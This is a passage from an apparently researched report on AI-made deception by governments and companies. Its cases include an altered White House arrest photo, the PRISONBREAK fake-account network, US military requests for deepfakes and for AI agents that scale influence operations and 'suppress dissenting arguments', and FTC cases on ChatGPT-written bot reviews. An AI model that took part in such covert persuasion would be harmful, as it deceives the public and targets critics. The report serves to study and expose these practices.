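Kushner soon tried Lichtman's approach on a smaller scale. On February 2 he asked the court to ease the conditions of Levy Armstrong's release, citing the altered photo among several examples of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith". The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* describes the four-page filing, in which he also argued that the government's conduct had already led the court to release her co-defendants without restrictions. That is her lawyer's interpretation of the court's reasons. By August, News From The States had also reported a series of errors by prosecutors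 and an offer to let 29 defendants plead guilty to a single misdemeanour.

None of this measures the picture's effect on potential jurors, which would require comparing the opinions of people who saw the altered photo with those of similar people who saw the original. The case does show that an official fake can harm its subject in a way that an anonymous one usually can't. The government that misrepresented Levy Armstrong's behaviour was also prosecuting her, and it could reach the public from which a court would draw her jury.

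### Testing the "meme" defence

Dorr's reply reused a line that the White House account had posted on July 20, 2025, "The memes will continue", nine days after the account wrote that nothing in the Constitution forbids "banger memes". *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) describes what the account was publishing at the time, such as cartoons of deportations and Trump as a Jedi. Trump's own account on Truth Social, his social media platform, showed his budget director as the Grim Reaper. When Trump posted a video of himself flying a jet and dumping excrement on protesters, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it satire. Pictures like these may be cruel or undignified, but the defence is sound against the charge of deception, because nobody will believe that the events happened.

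The best comparison is the White House's AI image of Senator Elizabeth Warren in tears, dressed as Madonna in the film *Evita*, posted after Warren criticised Trump's financial support for Argentina's president. Warren hadn't cried either, but the costume and film reference make the joke plain, and a viewer who misses the reference will still see that someone is mocking her.

The arrest photo has no such signal. It shows a real arrest on the day it happened, with a caption that reads like an announcement. To see it as a joke, a viewer must already know that Levy Armstrong did not cry, and the post gave no hint of that. Calling both images memes leaves out this difference, since both are open but the Warren picture is obvious and the arrest photo is realistic. David Rand, the Cornell researcher, told Huamani that the purpose of the arrest image seemed "much more ambiguous" than that of the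 earlier cartoons.

Many X users said straight away that the picture looked manipulated, which the White House's defenders can cite. But those users could compare it with Noem's version, which was already online, and people who reply to political posts pay more attention than most. The White House could also have kept the mockery without deceiving viewers, for example by drawing cartoon fountains of tears or posting the two pictures side by side.

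Other posts are harder to classify. In September 2025 Trump's account shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he promoted "medbeds", beds that supposedly cure diseases. Most viewers would find the claim absurd, but people who believe the medbed conspiracy theory might take a president's endorsement on a news channel as confirmation. When asked what Trump had meant to communicate, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that he likes to share memes and videos and to repost things he sees. Her explanation may well be true, but it doesn't address what viewers would think.

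Officials also have not said who wanted the tears in the arrest photo or why. Zach Henry, the Republican consultant, told Huamani that, as a general strategy, it is better if such posts provoke a fierce reaction because this helps them spread. If the White House shares this view, critics who expose a fake are helping to publicise it.

### How often official accounts post AI content

Tuquero found 36 posts using AI on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October, or about four a month. They had become more frequent since May. Twenty-one promoted Trump or his administration, 12 degraded opponents and three supported a policy message. The White House's X account had published at least 14 posts using AI.

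Like the Wesleyan ad counts, these figures probably miss subtle uses. People may not notice a small change to a real photograph unless the original turns up, so we can't tell from one confirmed case whether the arrest photo was a rare lapse or whether outsiders missed other edits like it.

Share counts don't measure how many people a post persuaded. Trump's most shared AI post in that period was a deepfake in which Chuck Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wears a sombrero. Truth Social users reshared it 19,400 times. Some may have done so because they found it funny or wanted to condemn it, not because they believed its false claim about the Democrats' reasons for the government shutdown.

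Official use of AI also makes it easier to dismiss real footage. In September 2025 a video circulated of somebody throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official had already confirmed to *Time* that the video was real and showed a contractor doing maintenance when Trump told reporters that it was AI. He then said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". The advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend.

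### The Homeland Security inventory

Federal law requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The Department of Homeland Security released its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026, six days after the arrest photo. Under "editing images, videos, or other public affairs materials using AI", the department listed two video generators, Google's Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos* calls this the first concrete evidence that the department uses such generators for content it shares with the public. The department uses Veo through Flow, a Google tool that can assemble whole videos with dialogue and background noise.

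The licence figure is imprecise, because agencies evidently choose from set bands when they fill in this kind of form. Two much smaller agencies give "1-100" for every tool they use. One is a commission that hears workplace safety disputes, in OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), and the other is the US International Trade Commission, in USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). Homeland Security's entry could mean 110 licences or 950. It also doesn't show how much the licences are used, since an employee with one might make a video every day or none at all.

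The entry doesn't identify any posts, so it can't show whether a particular recruitment advert or deportation video on the department's accounts was made with AI. Adobe offers a watermark that discloses AI use, but uploading and sharing can remove it. The inventory also doesn't establish the origin of the Levy Armstrong image, which the White House posted. The public can use Google's image tools too, so SynthID's first result and the department's use of Google software don't show that the department made the image.

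The entry has little detail because agencies are required to report so little. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial tools collectively, on the grounds that listing every use would be impracticable. For other uses, agencies may have to describe the system's outputs, the problem it is meant to solve and the date it came into use. The two small agencies' lists give little more than the product's name and a range for the number of licences.

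Stricter requirements, such as testing and an appeal process, apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A press office's video would rarely qualify, because nobody bases an official decision on it. An altered picture of a defendant could therefore fall outside the category even if it damaged her right to a fair trial.

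The inventories may also be incomplete. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 238 uses in the January release, but notes that the department's inspector general had earlier found 66 uses missing from its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. When the department revised the inventory in July, it deleted or downgraded several entries, some without explanation. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution says an inventory gives a sense of what an agency is "willing and/or able to reveal". The department's admission that it uses video generators is credible because it had little reason to make that up, but the absence of such tools from another agency's inventory is much weaker evidence that the agency doesn't use them.

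The form would be far more useful with a small addition, a required log of the AI-made or AI-altered items each agency published and the tool used for each. Outsiders could then check a suspicious post against the log. The inventory currently lists tools but not what agencies made with them, so it can't show which tool produced the fake arrest photo. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are entirely exempt from the inventory.

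### Other governments

The war in Gaza prompted official AI imagery from two democracies. In February 2025 Trump's account posted a video of "Trump Gaza", a strip of beach resorts where money falls from the sky. On October 9, as Israel and Hamas moved towards a ceasefire, the official X account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted an image of himself beside Trump, who was wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal. Netanyahu had nominated Trump for the prize that July, so the picture was probably meant to flatter him and lobby for the award. The next day the committee gave the prize to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado, and two days later Trump reposted the image. Anybody following the news would have understood the picture as a wish, but a viewer without that context could have believed that Trump had won.

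Some governments have used synthetic presenters and disclosed that they were synthetic. In November 2018 Xinhua, China's state news agency, introduced an AI newsreader modelled on one of its human presenters and said it could work around the clock and cut production costs. In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry, which was dealing with many citizens abroad because of Russia's invasion, introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson for consular news. The foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said the main purpose was to save diplomats time and resources.

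Neither government hid that its presenter was artificial, so viewers who knew this were not mistaken about who was speaking. Their beliefs about events still depended on the script, which at Xinhua comes from an agency that the Communist Party controls. In Ukraine, people wrote the statements, and the ministry added a code to the videos that linked to the text on its website. Viewers could use the link to check that a message was official, which matters because others could copy the spokesperson's face and voice.

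## Militaries and intelligence services: forensic investigations and planning documents

Ukraine's foreign ministry told viewers that its spokesperson was artificial, but an army or intelligence service that invents a person usually hides both the fabrication and its own role. Outsiders then have to work out who was responsible from the traces the operation leaves. They can also read some of the requests for technology that the US armed forces make to companies, because these are published, though a request doesn't prove that anyone built or used the technology.

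### The fake video of Evin Prison

On June 23, 2025, the day before a ceasefire ended a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80. While the strikes were apparently still under way, an X account called KarNiloufar posted a video that seemed to show an explosion at the prison's entrance. Several international news outlets republished it before BBC Persian called it a fabrication.

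*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, places the account in a network of more than 50 false X profiles, which the researchers named PRISONBREAK. They conclude that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network to provoke a revolt in Iran, but they write that they "cannot conclusively attribute" it.

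The accounts posted many other fakes besides the prison video, including a fake BBC Persian article about fleeing officials and AI footage of angry queues at cash machines. They also shared a protest song with new lyrics calling for revolution, in a video that used the likenesses of three well-known Iranian singers. All three live in Iran and have been in prison for supporting protests, so the video could have put them in danger again. One of them, Toomaj Salehi, had received a death sentence that was later overturned.

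Some of the deception needed no AI. Three accounts took protest videos that other people had posted days earlier and passed them off as scenes from their own neighbourhoods.

### Showing that the accounts were false

The researchers had to show that the accounts were connected before asking who ran them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who co-wrote the report, started with 37 accounts that posted the same content at the same hours, including identical strings of hashtags, and the final list has 53. About half had registered with the same uncommon email domain. They dated from 2023 but made 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. Posting increased in the morning, Tehran time, and declined after 6:30 p.m. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although X is mainly a phone app.

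Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, since real people also post from their desks during office hours. Together they are very hard to explain without a professional team, and Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic. Every account dates from 2023 according to the text, but the appendix gives February 2025 for one. That is either a misprint or an exception, and it makes little difference because 52 others match.

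None of this identifies a sponsor. The working hours fit Israel, but also most of the Middle East and parts of eastern Europe and east Africa.

### What the timing shows

Human Rights Watch found that the strikes took place between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. in Tehran. A PRISONBREAK account mentioned an explosion at 11:52, and KarNiloufar posted the fake video at 12:05. The earliest apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X appeared one minute later. From 12:36 the accounts urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates, assuring them that the area was safe. A second, professionally edited video followed within an hour after the bombing ended.

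The researchers think this sequence suggests that the operators knew about the attack in advance. This is their most important argument, but the 48 minutes between the first strike and the fake video weaken it. A practised team with a photograph of the gate and a video generator could perhaps have made a short clip in that time. The researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have done so without warning, but they think it less likely.

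The network's behaviour earlier in the war fits their explanation. On June 13, the day Israel first attacked, the network posted at least nine items showing supposed unrest or burning military vehicles. However, anyone expecting a war could have prepared such generic footage.

### Eliminating the alternatives

Fittarelli and colleagues compared possible sponsors using analysis of competing hypotheses. In this technique, the analyst lists the evidence and checks each item against every rival explanation, looking mainly for contradictions, because evidence that fits every explanation can't help to choose between them.

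| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli military action | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |
| Professional use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Open calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with an openly pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |
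| Activity began the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Posting times match a Middle Eastern working day | Fits | Unclear | Fits for some |
| Similar to other campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Israel's foreign minister reposted the prison video | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |

The table makes a third government look unlikely but does much less to distinguish between Israel and the United States. The only item that conflicts with American responsibility is the similarity to other campaigns, which matters only if a press investigation attributed those campaigns correctly. In their text, the researchers also count the posting times, the pro-Israel account and the minister's repost against the American explanation, but they mark all three as unclear in the table. They still rate the likelihood of American responsibility as "medium-high".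 Another argument against it is that US officials seem not to have known beforehand about Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Qatar that September, which suggests that Israel kept such plans to itself.

The ten items are also not all independent. The researchers inferred the operators' prior knowledge from the synchronised posts, so the top two rows are one piece of evidence. That evidence is much weaker if 48 minutes was enough time to make the video.

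The pro-Israel account TelAviv_Tehran openly used an AI-generated reporter called Sarina. The researchers have only medium confidence that the account coordinated with PRISONBREAK. They examined 83 accounts that had reposted one of its messages and judged that 70 were the kind that sell engagement. All 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK, but this may only mean that both bought from the same supplier. TelAviv_Tehran also posted its own AI video of the prison burning four minutes after KarNiloufar's post, which is stronger evidence of coordination.

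Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, reposted the fake video about an hour after it appeared and never retracted it. News organisations also believed it, so his repost is weak evidence that he knew where it came from. But the repost put a covert network's realistic fake on a minister's official account, where viewers had more reason to trust it.

The table covers only governments, but a well-funded exile group could also want an uprising and employ Persian speakers. The main reason to reject that explanation is again the timing. Israeli involvement is still the best explanation, because nothing in the table conflicts with it and several facts would otherwise be coincidences. But the evidence that the network was fake is far stronger than the evidence about who paid for it. X could probably settle who was behind it from its own records. The researchers sent X the list of accounts on September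 30, 2025, and had received no answer when they published.

There is little sign that the operation worked. Most of the posts calling people to the prison drew almost no response, though one with a video had 46,000 views. News outlets probably gave the first fake a much larger audience than the network could have reached on its own.

### What American special forces asked for

US Special Operations Command, which leads the military's elite units, publishes an open invitation for companies and laboratories to propose technology it wants. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces the February 2023 version, in which the command asks for more advanced deepfake or comparable technology to produce messages and run influence operations where it faces major rivals. It lists "disinformation campaigns" among the purposes, a term American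 officials usually reserve for what other countries do. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023), the command added this section in October 2022.

The next request, described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024), appeared in a 76-page list from the Joint Special Operations Command. The command wanted online personas that look like unique human beings but don't exist, complete with identity-card photographs and selfie videos. The stated purpose was to "gather information from public online forums". That is closer to spying than to propaganda, although the same personas could easily be used to spread propaganda.

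By 2025 the command wanted to automate this work. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* describes a list in which the command requested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would scan online discussion, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material to cite in support of friendly arguments. They would also study the profiles and networks of people trying to discredit the command's messages and use the findings to influence those people. As worded, the request could cover a journalist who exposes a false account. Planners also hoped to rehearse campaigns on simulated people and models of whole societies.

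These documents are wish lists, so a company would still have to offer a suitable system, the command would have to buy it, and a commander would have to use it. In the 2023 document, the command sought technology it could have within five to seven years. The public can't use the federal AI inventory to check whether any of these requests led to a purchase, because the Department of Defense is exempt from it. The documents are still good evidence of intent, because the command had no reason to pretend to want such tools.

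The 2025 request also conflicts with the command's public assurances. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that military rules require "human oversight and decision-making" for all AI tools and that these operations do not target Americans. But the request justifies automation by saying that online debate moves too fast for service members to keep up. Having a person approve every message would remove much of the speed that was the reason for buying the system, while having people approve only the general plan could let a false or dangerous message go out unread.

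### Pentagon-linked accounts since 2022

There is much better evidence that the US military used invented people before it made these requests. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave researchers data on them. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) found that the accounts had promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. The data covered a series of covert campaigns on eight platforms over almost five years. AI played a small part, supplying profile photographs for some of the invented people.

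The Washington Times (2022) noted that nobody had identified who was responsible. The connection to the Pentagon became clearer later. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 report, revisits the case in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026). Some of the false accounts had shared articles from websites whose footers named US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, as their sponsor. A month after the report came out, The Washington Post revealed that the Pentagon had ordered a broad review of its secret online operations. Ordering the review did not amount to admitting responsibility, but outsiders have nothing comparable for PRISONBREAK.

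Hardly anybody engaged with the 2022 accounts. Some of their content was lurid, including a rumour that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. According to DiResta, officials worried that the fake accounts could damage American credibility even when the information they spread was true.

In 2026 DiResta described seven news websites that may be the replacement. They publish in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish, and share code and other technical features. Four of them also share a web-tracking component with an older site that named Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics Information Technology, which held the original contract for a Special Operations Command programme of foreign-language websites, advertises all seven through Google. DiResta says this doesn't prove who assigns the work or controls what the sites publish.

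Somebody buys advertising to attract readers to the seven sites, which don't appear to use fake people for this. Posts from the sites' main X accounts had more than 67 million views, of which over 56 million went to Entorno Diario, an outlet for Latin America that has since closed. Its English-language account, with similar material, had 2,426 views. DiResta recovered 553 of Entorno Diario's articles and found that about 70% mentioned China or Chinese entities, apparently never favourably. But a check of 42 of the articles found only one major factual error, and the slant came from what the editors selected and how they framed it.

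The sites carry a general notice of US government funding, but their social media profiles don't, so most readers get accurate content from a source that is close to covert. Some readers suspected propaganda. About two dozen people asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check Entorno Diario's claims. Grok assessed the facts, but the replies DiResta reviewed didn't mention who was paying for the site. Across the network, DiResta found only one user who had correctly identified the US government as the funder.

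AI has a minor role here too. The Intercept found an AI-generated newsreader presenting one outlet's reports on Instagram. This is far less than the wish lists describe, but investigators find the operations that leave traces and may have missed others. The military may not have the tools it asked for, or it may use them where nobody has looked.

### Russia and China

Many observers blame Russia for the best-known wartime deepfake. In March 2022, as Byman and colleagues recount, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms appeared on a Ukrainian website and then on Russian channels. In November 2023, a similar video showed General Valery Zaluzhny, the head of Ukraine's armed forces. Russia had an obvious motive, but motive and benefit are weaker grounds for attribution than the technical evidence about PRISONBREAK.

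The Chinese case resembles the American wish lists, but it involves a seller's claims rather than a buyer's requests. GoLaxy began as a program for playing the board game Go. The Intercept summarises New York Times reporting that the company behind it privately claims it can shape public opinion for the Chinese government by scanning social media and quickly composing replies. The Times also reported that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of the US Congress. If the underlying documents are accurate, the campaigns would be proof of use. The claims about what the technology can do deserve more caution, since a company seeking government work has an incentive to exaggerate.

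AI companies have also caught contractors and state-linked groups using their models for such work.

### The argument from military necessity

The main argument for these tools is that rivals already have them. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US military, told The Intercept that groups in China had designed AI systems for "public opinion warfare". He said that countering campaigns on that scale probably requires AI on the same scale.

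Yayboke makes a more detailed case in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Yayboke argues that who receives a message and when matters just as much as what it says, though American debate concentrates on the content. AI agents could map the websites and platforms people use in a closed country, with humans checking the sources the agents choose. Other agents would follow those sources, alert commanders to changes in mood, and suggest when and where to release a message. They could also write the message. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI and may have a commercial interest in the idea.

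Yayboke would bar the United States from using such systems at home or encouraging harm to civilians, and would keep people in control at several stages. Within those limits, Yayboke argues in the commentary that America need not "play fair" with foreign targets who won't restrain themselves.

Military tradition supports part of this, since the law of war permits ruses. Besides the faked orders that Jensen and Crockett discuss, Byman and colleagues list camouflage, decoys and false intelligence meant for interception. A faked video that sends a column down the wrong road without killing anyone seems no worse than a faked radio message that does the same. Andrew Lohn, formerly of the US National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers were misled into expecting a Tuesday night raid on Wednesday morning.

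This is a good defence of deceiving soldiers, but most of the known operations targeted civilians. PRISONBREAK told ordinary people to go to a prison that aircraft had bombed less than half an hour earlier. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly run accounts that called a Chinese Covid vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. The Intercept mentions no AI in that campaign, but it shows what a democracy's military was willing to tell foreign civilians, and automation would let it do the same with fewer staff.

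### Spillover, credibility and imitation

Critics' most practical objection is that nobody can confine a fake to its target audience. A retired American officer told Byman and colleagues that it is very difficult to keep a deepfake to one audience: "You can't control it." Publishing in a foreign language helps less than it used to, because automatic translation is easy and people can understand pictures without it. International news outlets quickly spread the Evin video to audiences far outside Iran.

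Spillover can also do unnoticed damage at home. In Byman and colleagues' example, the U.S. government fakes evidence that a dictator is persecuting a minority. Members of that minority living in the United States then fear for their relatives and lobby Congress because of the fake evidence.

The loss of credibility may come much later. One expert imagined a newspaper revealing, six or twelve months afterwards, how an American administration had fooled Vladimir Putin. Real evidence that Washington released in the next crisis would then be easier to dismiss. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told The Intercept in 2023 that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire" because deepfakes cast doubt on all information, real or fake. These predictions are reasonable, but the experts had not measured any loss of trust.

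Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warned in 2024 that American use of deepfakes would encourage other militaries to use them too. There is little evidence for this. The Zelensky deepfake appeared before the first American request, and governments that already fake videos don't need an American example. The argument is stronger for countries that haven't decided whether to use deepfakes, especially allies that might hesitate to do what Washington condemns.

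Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, said in 2025 that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", partly because planners who know little about a country may rely on a model that produces the answers they want. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better-written messages can still serve a bad plan.

### A proposed review before any government deepfake

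Some of these critics would rather control the practice than rely on a ban. Meserole co-wrote *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which borrows from how the US government handles newly discovered software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw may want to keep it secret and use it against an enemy, but American computers stay exposed until the manufacturer fixes it. So the agency notifies a central office, which alerts contacts at ten agencies within one business day. These contacts try to agree on whether to exploit or disclose the flaw, vote if they can't, and may appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. A deepfake poses a similar conflict, because it may help one operation while making the public's information worse.

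In 2024 Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian proposed a full procedure for approving government deepfakes. They put five invented scenarios to six experts, including retired generals, a former intelligence chief and a former White House lawyer. Under the procedure, an agency that wants a deepfake would describe its content, its expected effect, and what would happen if the truth came out. A commission chaired by a senior National Security Council official would then review the request. Its members would come from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and from the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. It might also include someone from outside government, with a security clearance, to represent the public. The presumption would be against use. The president would have to approve any exception, but could delegate that decision to the defence secretary during a war.

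The commission would work through seven questions. As far as outsiders know, nobody reviewed the Evin video this way, but it is a useful test case.

| Question | Applied to the Evin video |
|---|---|
| Will it work, and would an honest method do as well? | Apparently genuine footage appeared a minute later. |
| Who will see it? | Anyone on X, and then the audiences of news outlets. |
| Could it harm civilians? | Related posts sent people towards a prison that had just been bombed. |
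| Is it lawful? | Disputed, but armies must take constant care to spare civilians. |
| Whom does it portray? | No leader or other prominent person. |
| What is the goal? | Apparently a revolt, not protection from an immediate threat. |
| Can anybody trace it? | Researchers named a likely sponsor within four months. |

The video does badly on most of these questions, which suggests that they can be used to identify a harmful proposal. A fake that only a few enemy officers were likely to see would do better. All but one of the experts were enthusiastic about a company planting flawed copies of its own secret designs for thieves to steal, because only people who commit a crime would see the fakes. All the experts rejected a government deceiving its own population.

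A retired American military leader wanted presidential approval for a deepfake of any national leader, while the former White House lawyer thought the CIA could decide alone if the deepfake was part of a covert operation the president had already approved. That exception could cover most cases, since intelligence agencies would often be the ones seeking approval. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the commission was doing its job. Byman, Gao and colleagues call the existing process for software flaws "murky", and most of what the public knows about it comes from one document released in 2017.

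The larger difficulty is that the commission would review deepfakes one at a time, while Special Operations Command has asked for agents that answer posts in real time. No president can approve thousands of replies individually. Most of the replies would also be text from invented people, which the proposal doesn't clearly cover. Reviewers would have to approve the system before it runs, specify whom it may address, which claims it may make and when a person must intervene, and then inspect a sample of its replies.

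## Companies and universities: enforcement cases and an undisclosed experiment

Fittarelli and colleagues had to infer who ran PRISONBREAK from posting times and registration details, but when a company runs fake accounts, a regulator can sometimes obtain its emails. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a business to hand over documents. In 2026 it published emails from a seller of children's supplements that had paid for automated accounts that posed as admirers.

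### TruHeight's automated customers

TruHeight sells gummies, capsules and protein shakes that supposedly make children taller. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC* (TruHeight's legal name), the company hired a contractor in May 2023 to run Facebook and Instagram profiles that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The profiles commented on TruHeight's pages and replied to real visitors, sometimes describing experiences with the products. Eden Stelmach, one of two chief executives, told the contractor to use different internet addresses "to avoid facebook detection".

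By October Stelmach was complaining that the company had lost almost 50 bots to suspension in a week, and that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people". The contractor replied that TruHeight had about 176 accounts, of which 97 still worked, and that people or platforms flagged only 15 of every 100 comments, which ChatGPT wrote. The contractor was defending its work to an unhappy client, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of how many readers noticed. The loss of 45% of the accounts in about five months is better evidence that the fakes were poor, at least with 2023 models.

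AI was only one part of the scheme. Employees also wrote five-star reviews themselves, including one from the supposed parent of a 13-year-old who had grown an inch, and customers got free products or discounts for giving five stars. The FTC's April 2026 announcement says that employees wrote several thousand reviews, but the complaint says only that the website held several thousand five-star reviews and that "numerous" ones were fake, which could mean far fewer.

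TruHeight settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC's final order sets a $4 million judgment but suspends the rest once the company and its two chief executives pay $750,000, because they could not afford the full sum.

### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21, 2024. It forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews or testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also forbids them to buy reviews that they know or should know are false. The rule's text doesn't mention AI, so it treats a review that ChatGPT wrote the same as one that an employee wrote.

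Another clause bans buying fake signs of social media influence, including comments from bots. The FTC charged TruHeight over its bots under the older, general ban on deceptive practices instead, probably because the only dated evidence about them is from 2023, before the rule took effect. The same conduct today would probably break the rule as well. A political party or ministry that bought fake supporters to look popular with voters probably would not break it, because the clause applies to anyone but covers only fakes that serve a commercial purpose.

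Other recent cases involve companies accused of deceiving customers without AI. In May 2026 the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised home repairs but employed no technicians. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the owner, staff and relatives allegedly wrote reviews and attached photographs of real people to make the reviews look genuine. SHEIN, the clothing retailer, agreed in November to pay $100 million over several complaints, including that it had suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America.

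### The case against Rytr

The FTC has been much less willing to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible. Rytr, an AI writing service, offered "Testimonial & Review" as one of 43 kinds of text. The FTC's September 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, describes a user who entered little more than "dog shampoo" and got a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose "pup has been smelling better than ever". The FTC argued that such reviews would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them, because the tool made up details the user had not supplied.

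According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated more than 39,200 in one month for replica designer handbags and watches.

Rytr settled with the FTC in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering a review generator. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement, after President Trump told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review orders that might burden AI innovation.

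The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the supplier of a tool can be liable for a customer's deception if it provides the deceptive marketing material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows (or has reason to know) that the customer will use the product to deceive. The Commission found none of these in the complaint. Rytr could help an honest customer with a first draft, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published any of the reviews. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and printers.

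The complaint doesn't describe any attempt to find Rytr's text on review sites, which is a real weakness. But the comparison with pencils is poor, because a pencil maker can't see what its customers write. Rytr had records of an account that generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies, far too many to be based on a customer's own experience. Even if the feature had innocent uses, Rytr arguably had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. A narrower case about those accounts, with examples of published reviews, would have been much harder to dismiss.

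After the reversal, a business that posts a fake review is still liable, but a case against the company whose model wrote the review is less likely. This makes the tool maker's own usage policy, and its willingness to enforce that policy, more important.

Enforcement cases like these are good evidence of intent and method, but they are a poor basis for estimating the amount of commercial deception, because they include only what a regulator could prove and may not resemble the rest. TruHeight's executives wrote down what they wanted and why. A more careful company could give the same instructions by phone, or ask a marketing agency for "engagement" and never learn how the agency produced it. Rytr's records give some idea of what enforcement misses. On that one fairly small service, 630 subscribers had each generated over 100 reviews, and the complaint names none of them.

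### Invented authors and synthetic performers

Journalists rather than regulators exposed the fake authors at *Sports Illustrated*. In November 2023 the website Futurism reported that the magazine had published product reviews by people who did not seem to exist, with portraits that were for sale on sites offering AI-generated faces. While Futurism was investigating, some of these authors disappeared and their articles reappeared under new names. KTVZ's *Sports Illustrated deletes articles published under fake author names*, a CNN report, says that the new authors' portraits were also for sale.

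The publisher, Arena Group, blamed a contractor, AdVon Commerce, and said the contractor's writers had used pen names to protect their privacy. It removed the articles and ended the partnership. Arena denied that AI had written them, although Fortune (2023) notes that Futurism had quoted an unnamed person at the magazine about the use of AI. A pen name can protect a real writer, but that doesn't explain why one article had two invented authors in succession. Whether or not AI wrote the articles, readers were misled, because they had no way to find out who was recommending a product or whether that person had tried it.

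New York has since passed a law that, since June 9, 2026, has required anyone who makes a commercial advertisement with a "synthetic performer" to disclose it conspicuously. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that the term covers a digital figure that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real person. The definition therefore excludes deepfakes of celebrities. Penalties are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which are small sums for a large advertiser.

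Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty to disclose applies whether or not the advertisement is misleading. An advertisement showing an AI-generated woman silently drinking coffee needs a disclaimer. So does one in which an AI-generated mother says that gummies made her daughter taller, but the disclaimer wouldn't make her claim true.

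Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* also lists exemptions for audio-only advertisements and for AI used solely to translate a human performer's words. So under this law, a company may use AI to show a real spokesman speaking fluent Korean without any notice, much as Indian campaigns dubbed their candidates' speeches.

### Public comments on clean air rules

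Companies also want to influence the officials who regulate them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 to reject a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, a number its spokesperson called unusually high.

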